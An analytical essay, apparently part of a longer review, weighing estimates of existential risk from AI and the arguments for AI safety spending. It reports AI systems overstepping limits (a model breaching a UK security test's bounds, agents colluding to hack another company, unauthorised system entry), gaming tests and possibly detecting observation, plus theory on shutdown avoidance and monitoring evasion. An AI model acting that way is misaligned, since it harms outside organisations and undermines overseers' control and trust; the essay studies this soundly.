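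But a system that took power against people's wishes would have shown that its goals differ from theirs. If it filled the universe with machines that feel nothing, the fraction would be zero, and if it created minds that suffer, the fraction could be negative. If the AI future is as bad as the human one is good, the best delay in the example grows from 40 to 47 years. Nobody knows how to test whether a machine is conscious, let alone compare two civilisations that don't yet exist. This uncertainty is a reason to wait if research could reduce it.

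Another problem with Barnett's argument is that people alive now would still die in a takeover that killed everyone. Häggström notes that Bostrom hasn't joined those who welcome the replacement of humans by AI. Bostrom's reason for haste is that living people could gain very long lives, which they would not get if machines replaced them.

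## Where the risk estimates come from and which conclusions they support

Every calculation so far assumes a probability of catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% for this century, Jones uses 1% for a danger ten years away, and Bostrom tries values from 5% to 95%. No AI system has caused a disaster on this scale, so the probability can't be measured from past cases. People instead estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument, surveying AI researchers, or asking experienced forecasters.

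### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Ord has explained his 10% estimate of AI risk over the next century as the product of two guesses. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Someone who keeps the second guess but now thinks people are almost certain to build such a system would put the risk at about 20%.

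*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the argument into six steps, each with a deadline of 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps being true.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
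| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third step only 40% because a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. He also expected smaller accidents to give people some warning before the fourth step. The fifth is uncertain because AI could cause $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, without coming close to ending human control.

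Small changes to the probabilities of the steps change the result a lot. Lowering each of the first five by ten percentage points reduces the result to 1.8%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got about 1% and 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith also worried that an argument with more steps tends to get a lower total, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain and find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. He rewrote the argument with three steps and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to his first numbers. He would add a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He also thought the estimate might be too high, because such specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong and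 his friends and colleagues were mostly people who already worried about AI.

The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021. If both are certain and the other four probabilities stay the same, the product is about 10%. But that is the chance that humans permanently lose power, and they might lose it without dying. Jones's model and the donor's comparison with malaria nets count deaths, so anyone who puts Carlsmith's figure into them also has to estimate how many people would die.

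### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Carlsmith's third and fourth steps rely partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual defences of this idea are too weak to support an argument for existential catastrophe, which has to show that many kinds of AI system would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

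Researchers have many examples of AI systems with slightly wrong goals. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about a much more capable system, since a model can give the right answer to a moral question and still act differently when carrying out a task.

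In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains how a system could understand morality without behaving morally. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had suggested that a superintelligence able to reason about ethics would give up a destructive goal. Häggström answers that it would judge any new goal by the one it already had. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would usually keep that goal, because changing it would not lead to more paperclips. This argument works if the system has a single overriding goal, but Thorstad doubts that training on a vast range of human writing would produce such a goal.

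Other researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. In a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent moves between states that carry different rewards. For most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves it with no options, so it will usually avoid shutdown.

Thorstad imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Most agents in the model should go there voluntarily because it offers so many options. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting options doesn't predict what it will do. The proof also provides little evidence about which goals training will produce. A well-brought-up person isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

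These are good objections to the proof, but Carlsmith's argument requires less than Thorstad demands, only that some of the systems in use seek power and that people fail to stop them. Carlsmith also gives a 60% chance that safe systems won't be much harder to build. Thorstad's paper is therefore a reason to lower two of the six probabilities, though he doesn't say by how much. Cutting the third from 40% to 10% and the fourth from 65% to 30%, for example, would lower the final estimate from 5.1% to 0.6%.

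### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

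| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will human inability to control future AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. The choice between median and mean makes an even bigger difference, because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities that make the means much higher. Someone who trusted every respondent equally and wanted to calculate an expected value should use the mean, about 15%, while the median is less affected by a few extreme answers.

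Wording also affects forecasts of when AI will match people. *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, a forum post on the results, notes that respondents gave much later dates for the "full automation of labor" than for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. These two milestones should arrive at around the same time.

There is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the survey's result, even if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers say that their invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But many of the answers therefore came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

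Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. The organisers think only a small share of researchers refused for reasons like his.

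People may also say 5% when they mean "unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, found that members of the public put the risk of human extinction at 5% when they answered in percentages. When others answered in odds, after being given examples of very rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's researchers, commenting on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the effect to be smaller for experts but had no test of how much smaller.

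Experts may disagree partly because some know the arguments less well than others. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, which Growiec and Prettner cite as one source of the disagreement. This could be a reason to give more weight to researchers who have studied the danger, but people often choose to study it because they are already worried.

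### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts, worked in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, and gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

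The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 remain.

| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of debate hardly changed this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence that supported their own side. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

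Participants gave more practical explanations. Many found the work tiring and the written comments slow. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One superforecaster thought about half the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century, because many colleagues saw the latest progress as another round of hype.

A follow-up question supports part of this. In that later survey, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at about 1% if they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. They had finished their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. If human-level AI by 2070 now seems very likely, their view is better read as closer to 1% than to 0.38%, which is still well below the experts' estimate.

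The selection of experts is another problem, because about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. The organisers also showed participants earlier estimates, several of them exactly 5%, which may have moved their answers closer to 5%.

Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. This gives some support for choosing AI safety if a donor has already decided to fund work on existential risk, but it doesn't help with choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because the participants weren't offered that choice.

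### Were the experts right about anything else?

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with those answers. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

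This is evidence against the superforecasters' view that AI progress was mostly hype. It is weaker evidence about whether powerful AI will kill people, which is much of the remaining disagreement. Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

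The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so their accuracy so far is no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Estimates from 2026

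The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. In the rapid case, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. These are the experts' medians.

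| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress in AI, experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to it. At today's population, a 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity means at least that many.

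Other recent estimates depend heavily on who answers. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that from AI. In February, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential risk and AI safety communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among people attending a Harvard event on the subject, who answered before hearing the speakers.

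Some individual researchers give even higher estimates. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner list the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

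### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to an AI takeover has happened. They can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections or wars carries over to events this rare.

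They also argue that when a democratic government limits people's freedom, it owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on somebody's judgement doesn't provide any. They would prefer governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

AI Impacts answers the objection that nobody should guess about such uncertain events in two ways. It points out that its survey disproved a common belief that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and that a government that rushes a technology is also acting on a guess about its dangers, even if it never writes the guess down. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people's actions in general. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough, and thinks the right response is often to research the danger urgently rather than to base policy on the exact number.

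The reply shows that governments can't avoid guessing, but it gives them no way to choose between a guess of 0.01% and one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is strongest against a ban or a long delay, which would stop people from doing things they want to do. It is weaker against a research budget, because governments routinely pay for research into uncertain dangers. The unreliability of the estimates matters more when the plausible ones would lead to different decisions.

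### What the estimates imply for each decision

Most of the risk estimates lead to the same decision about a small government budget for AI safety. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly up to 2100. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of AI safety work would then pay for itself if it removed about 3% of the decade's risk. At the tournament experts' 3%, it would have to remove about 0.4% of the decade's risk. An official who thinks the work has a reasonable chance of succeeding could therefore approve the money without deciding which group is right. At LeCun's figure, the work wouldn't pay for itself even if it removed all of the risk.

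Jones's much larger budgets are more sensitive to the risk estimate. In his original model, the optimal spending is zero if the risk in the next decade is below about 0.24%. The table applies the model to four estimates, first with the risk spread evenly and then with all of it in the next ten years. The last column also places all the risk in the next ten years, but counts ten years of costs where Jones counted one.

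| Estimate | Risk per decade if even | Best share of GDP if even | Best share if all within ten years | With all ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 6% | 27% | 3% |
| AI researchers, 5% within 100 years | 0.5% | 9% | 33% | 8% |
| Ord, 10% within 100 years | 1% | 16% | 40% | 16% |

If the risk is spread evenly and the model includes all the costs, none of the four estimates justifies any spending for the sake of people alive now. The estimates in the last two rows are also too high without adjustment, because the researchers and Ord included outcomes in which people lose control but survive.

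For a donor who counts only living people, $1 billion of safety work has to remove about 0.6% of the risk to match the best health charities if the 0.38% estimate is right, but only 0.08% of it if the risk is 3%.

Decisions about delaying superintelligence depend on whether the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and by how much. If only living people's lifespans count and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's simplest model recommends launching once the risk falls below 19%. Every survey and tournament median for AI experts in general is below that threshold, so those estimates imply no delay, while Irving's 50% would justify waiting more than nine years. If later generations count and the threshold is about 0.7%, the superforecasters' estimate still implies no delay, but an estimate of 3% implies a delay of about 14 years, and 5% about 19.

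Those delays are based on using a forecast for the whole century as an estimate of the danger of a launch today. The forecast probably understates that danger, because forecasters expect people to take some precautions before they build such powerful AI. A legislature would need an estimate of the risk from the particular system a company wants to launch.

### When the danger might come

The timing of the risk can therefore change the best budget from nothing to 5% of GDP, even if the total risk stays the same. The forecast risk isn't spread evenly over time. In the tournament, the superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at almost zero before 2030 and at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points per decade after that. The 2026 panel's medians for rapid progress imply a risk of about one percentage point in the four and a half years to 2030, two points per decade until 2050, and one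 point per decade after that.

Expected dates for advanced AI have moved much closer. Field cites an earlier AI Impacts survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

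The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted the same month, Erdil put the chance that rapidly improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Suppose that AI of this kind has a 5% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives. The AI Futures Project's forecast then implies a risk of about 2% to 3% before 2028, and Erdil's implies about 1% before 2029. Someone who is almost sure that such AI will arrive within ten years would put the risk over that period at close to 5%. Erdil thinks full automation is more likely to come after 2036 than before, so his ten-year risk would be below 2.5%.

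That difference greatly changes the best budget for a finance ministry that uses Jones's model with all the costs included. At 5%, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. At 2.5%, just above the level at which spending becomes worthwhile, it is about 0.6%. But people disagree even more about how dangerous the technology would be once it existed. The superforecasters' 1%, which assumes human-level AI by 2070, is a tenth of what Carlsmith's last four steps imply, although his figure includes disempowerment without death.

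A very near danger also leaves less time to reduce it, so money a government approves now may do little about a system that arrives in 2027. That strengthens the case for measures that work quickly, including delaying the system. If the danger is decades away, a government can start with a modest budget and wait for better evidence.

The date matters much less to longtermists, because extinction in 2090 would destroy almost as much of a very long future as extinction in 2030. If the superforecasters' 0.38% risk is spread evenly over the century, it gives living people little reason to pay for a large safety programme. But for someone who expects 100 trillion future people, the same risk still amounts to an expected loss of 380 billion lives.

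## The charge that the argument cannot be proved wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can estimate the risk from AI reliably. Other critics go further and say that nothing could count against the argument for AI safety, but they mean different things by this. Some point out that a forecast of extinction can come true only when nobody is left to check it. Others complain that people who fear AI treat both good and bad behaviour by AI systems as support for their view. Critics of longtermism add that if the future is large enough, the expected-value calculation favours AI safety however low the probability of extinction is.

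### A forecast nobody can confirm

Whether people can disprove a forecast of extinction depends on how confident the forecast is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill every human. If a company built one and people were still alive and in charge decades later, that would disprove the claim.

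Lower probabilities are harder to test. Suppose someone thinks a 10% chance of extinction this century and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right. Humanity's survival would have a 90% chance under the first forecast and a 99.6% chance under the second. If humanity survived, the probability that the higher forecast was right would fall only from 50% to about 47%, so even a century of waiting would provide little evidence for choosing between them.

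Many of the disasters people fear would leave survivors who could observe what had happened. An event that killed 5 billion people, the threshold Shulman and Thornley use, would leave more than 3 billion alive. Waiting for such a disaster would still be a terrible way to test the argument. A better test would use claims that researchers can check while AI systems are still too weak to do much damage.

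### When good and bad behaviour both seem to fit

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the two don't offer such claims. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think a theory about how training shapes AI systems should predict something about present systems, and that otherwise it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

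Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which chatbots resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions, and say one would expect such behaviour if AI systems have alien drives. They treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could discount anyone's friendliness in a similar way. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without a specific reason.

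If bad behaviour makes someone more worried, good behaviour has to make them less worried, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose a system with dangerous goals would pass a safety test 90% of the time and a safe one 99%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is dangerous should raise that estimate to 91% if it fails, but lower it only to 48% if it passes. After twenty independent passes, the estimate should fall to 13%. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a single friendly answer proves little, but a long record of good behaviour should count for more.

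The record is weaker evidence if a dangerous system can detect when it is being tested, since it could then pass all twenty tests. This is already a practical problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how one of the AI company's models went beyond the limits of a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being watched.

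Barnett and colleagues' own explanation, that the bad behaviour on the list is human rather than alien, has a similar weakness. Language models learn from human writing, and people have done almost every kind of harm, so "human drives" would also fit nearly any misbehaviour. The explanation isn't very reassuring either, because a person with superhuman abilities could be extremely dangerous.

The two sides disagree most about how much we can learn from present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. If so, good behaviour now tells us little about later systems. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, any more than Microsoft can today.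 They expect people to find and fix problems during that period, as OpenAI did between its first GPT model and GPT-5.

Some people who worry about AI do accept good behaviour as evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

Both sides had a new incident to interpret in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives an outside account. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.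 A blog post from Don't Worry About the Vase, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), called the findings "exactly what has been predicted". It also stressed that many agents wanted to help one another and to gain knowledge and abilities.

Barnett and colleagues could reply that the agents were trying to do well on a test by improper means, and that their essay had named this kind of behaviour as one of the most plausible risks. The fairest way to judge the incident is against earlier predictions. Carlsmith's fourth step, from 2021, was that some AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. The agents sought access that nobody had given them, but caused nowhere near that much damage. The incident should make that step seem somewhat more likely. It also counts against the idea that AI systems steadily become easier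 to control, but is much weaker evidence about whether later systems would kill everyone.

### When a larger future can outweigh any probability

In a 2020 response to the draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Vaden Masrani objects that longtermists can always make their preferred cause rank highest, because they can choose figures for both the size of the future and the probability of changing it, and no data restrict either choice. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations.

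In one of Masrani's examples from the draft, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of grants could slightly improve life under a repressive world government. If they assume a quadrillion future people, a $10,000 donation does as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas spending it on malaria nets would save about three. If they had assumed ten trillion people, the donation would have done only as much good as saving one life, which is less than the nets would do.

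The table shows how this freedom affects the case for AI safety. It gives the cost of each expected life saved, assuming, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk of extinction from AI. For comparison, the best health charities save a life for about $5,000.

| Risk from AI | Counting 8.2 billion people | Counting 100 trillion | Counting 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,200 | 10 cents | under 1 cent |
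| 0.01% | $120,000 | $10 | under 1 cent |
| 1 in a million | $12 million | $1,000 | under 1 cent |
| 1 in 100 million | $1.2 billion | $100,000 | under 1 cent |

If only people alive today count, a sceptic can defeat the case by showing that the risk is below about 0.24%. Even if money spent on AI safety removed all of the risk, it would do more good at the health charities at any risk below 1 in 41,000, because there are only 8.2 billion people to save. For a donor who gives later generations some weight but counts no more than 20 billion people in total, the threshold is also fixed, at 0.1%.

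If the future holds 100 trillion people, the sceptic has to show that the risk is below 1 in 5 million. That is much harder, but the argument could still be proved wrong. With 10²⁴ people, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the threshold is 1 in 50 quadrillion, and no realistic evidence about AI could show that the risk is so low. Masrani's complaint is therefore strongest when someone answers a low risk estimate by switching to a larger future, and weaker against longtermists who settle on a number of people first and accept the result. Thorstad's model also limits which numbers they can choose, since a high risk in every later century would make the expected future short.

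Masrani adds that anyone could use the same method against existential risk itself. A person could invent a class of disasters, assign them a tiny probability and an even greater harm, and demand all the money for preventing them. This is a good reason to distrust a case for AI safety that depends on the largest estimates of harm.

Another of Masrani's arguments is less convincing. The number of possible futures is infinite, because one can always add another in which somebody shouts a different number. Since there is no natural way to say what share of an infinite set ends in disaster, Masrani concludes that the expected size of the future is undefined. But tomorrow also has infinitely many versions, and forecasters can still give a chance of rain by sorting them into wet and dry. The harder problem for longtermists is that people can't foresee what they will later discover. Masrani points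 out that someone in the year 1200 couldn't have given the internet a low probability, because they couldn't have thought of it.

Popper's standard also applies only to factual claims. No experiment could show that future people matter, or that people alive now do. A critic who rejects longtermism because it can't be tested would have to reject every other moral view for the same reason. The claims about how many people will live, how dangerous AI is and what safety work achieves are factual, so they do need evidence.

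### Acting before there is proof

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that people who manage risks can't wait for that evidence to be conclusive. The worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

An emergency department admits many patients who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones. Price thinks wrongly dismissing the risk of an AI catastrophe would do so much harm that most of the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside. As an example of placing the burden on those who give the warning instead, he describes the space shuttle *Challenger*,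 which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI. But his principle implies a much stricter limit. A plane crash might kill 200 people, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill 41 million times as many. To keep the expected number of deaths equally low, the risk would have to be about 1 in 400 trillion. No engineer could show that any powerful technology is that safe, so critics could never meet the burden of proof.

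Price's principle works better as a reason to investigate a danger than as a test that a technology must pass before anyone may use it. It supports a modest government research budget, since an investigation costs little compared with what could be lost. But a donor can't use it to decide whether the same money would do more good in a malaria programme. It also doesn't settle whether to delay superintelligence, since a delay could lead to deaths too. Price responds to the worry about tiny probabilities by saying that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny, so his case also depends on those estimates.

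### Claims that researchers can test sooner

Researchers can investigate many of the conditions that would have to hold before AI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the danger from its models into numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong concealed abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. It also lists ways these claims could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models in use that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had changed its rating of the risk from its models to low.

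In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the August rating was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document.

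If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the risk should rise as the models become more capable, even if their behaviour in tests stays the same. Someone who thinks the models are safe because Anthropic trained them well would expect the risk to stay low. Future models will give evidence about who is right, although some of it may come late.

Companies can also decide in advance what would count as a warning, as Anthropic has done for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check such judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,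 because Anthropic removed it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Claims that AI is safe can be just as hard to test as claims that it is dangerous. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who helped to investigate the July incident, wants outside researchers to form specific hypotheses about the risk and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

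Even a very large search can mislead if people ignore the conditions the models were working in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity. The company found four cases in which a model had entered real outside systems without permission, and no others as serious. That is a far lower rate than 9 in 43, but in most of the records the model probably had no chance to do this, while the UK institute had deliberately given the model it tested internet access.

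The table lists some observations that should change an estimate of the risk.

| Question | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Do serious incidents become rarer as models improve? | They stay as common or increase, given the same opportunities | They become much rarer in real use as well as in tests |
| Do models behave well when they can't tell that someone is testing them? | They behave noticeably worse | They behave the same |
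| Do agents with unrelated tasks seek access or resources they don't need? | They often do, and hide it | They rarely do, even when it would help them |
| Can investigators find a harmful goal that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model? | They often miss it | They reliably find it, even in the most capable models |
| Can outside testers get round the monitoring? | They can, and fixes soon fail | They can't, even with a model's help |

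How far an observation should move the estimate depends on how much more or less likely the observation is if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Suppose someone puts the risk over the next ten years at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95, and then observes something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The odds become 15 to 95, and the risk rises to about 14%. If the observation is a third as likely instead, the risk falls to about 1.7%.

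If the estimated risk fell to 1.7%, the best safety budget in Jones's model with all ten years of costs would drop from about 8% of GDP a year to nothing. A donor who counts only living people would still prefer AI safety to the health charities, provided that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, even a 14% risk is too low to justify a delay. A second independent observation of the same strength would raise the estimate to 32%, and the best delay in the model would then be about five years.

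## The charge that the argument serves its makers' interests

Anthropic writes the main reports on whether its own models are dangerous, and many of the people who estimate the risk from AI work in a field that gets more money when the estimates are high. Critics therefore ask who benefits from the case for AI safety. Some say it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, and others say it helps the largest companies keep out rivals. Some people, including some in the effective altruism movement, also suspect that advocates began to stress people alive today because appeals to future generations persuade fewer listeners.

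### Extinction and present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that people building AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised groups. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because it is possible to write safety protocols for those.

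Even if this history is right, it doesn't show whether an AI system could kill everyone. It matters more for the largest longtermist estimates, which depend on valuing a future full of digital minds, than for estimates that count only people alive today. Gebru and Torres also advise against trying to build AGI, so following their advice would do more to prevent superintelligence than most AI companies' proposals would.

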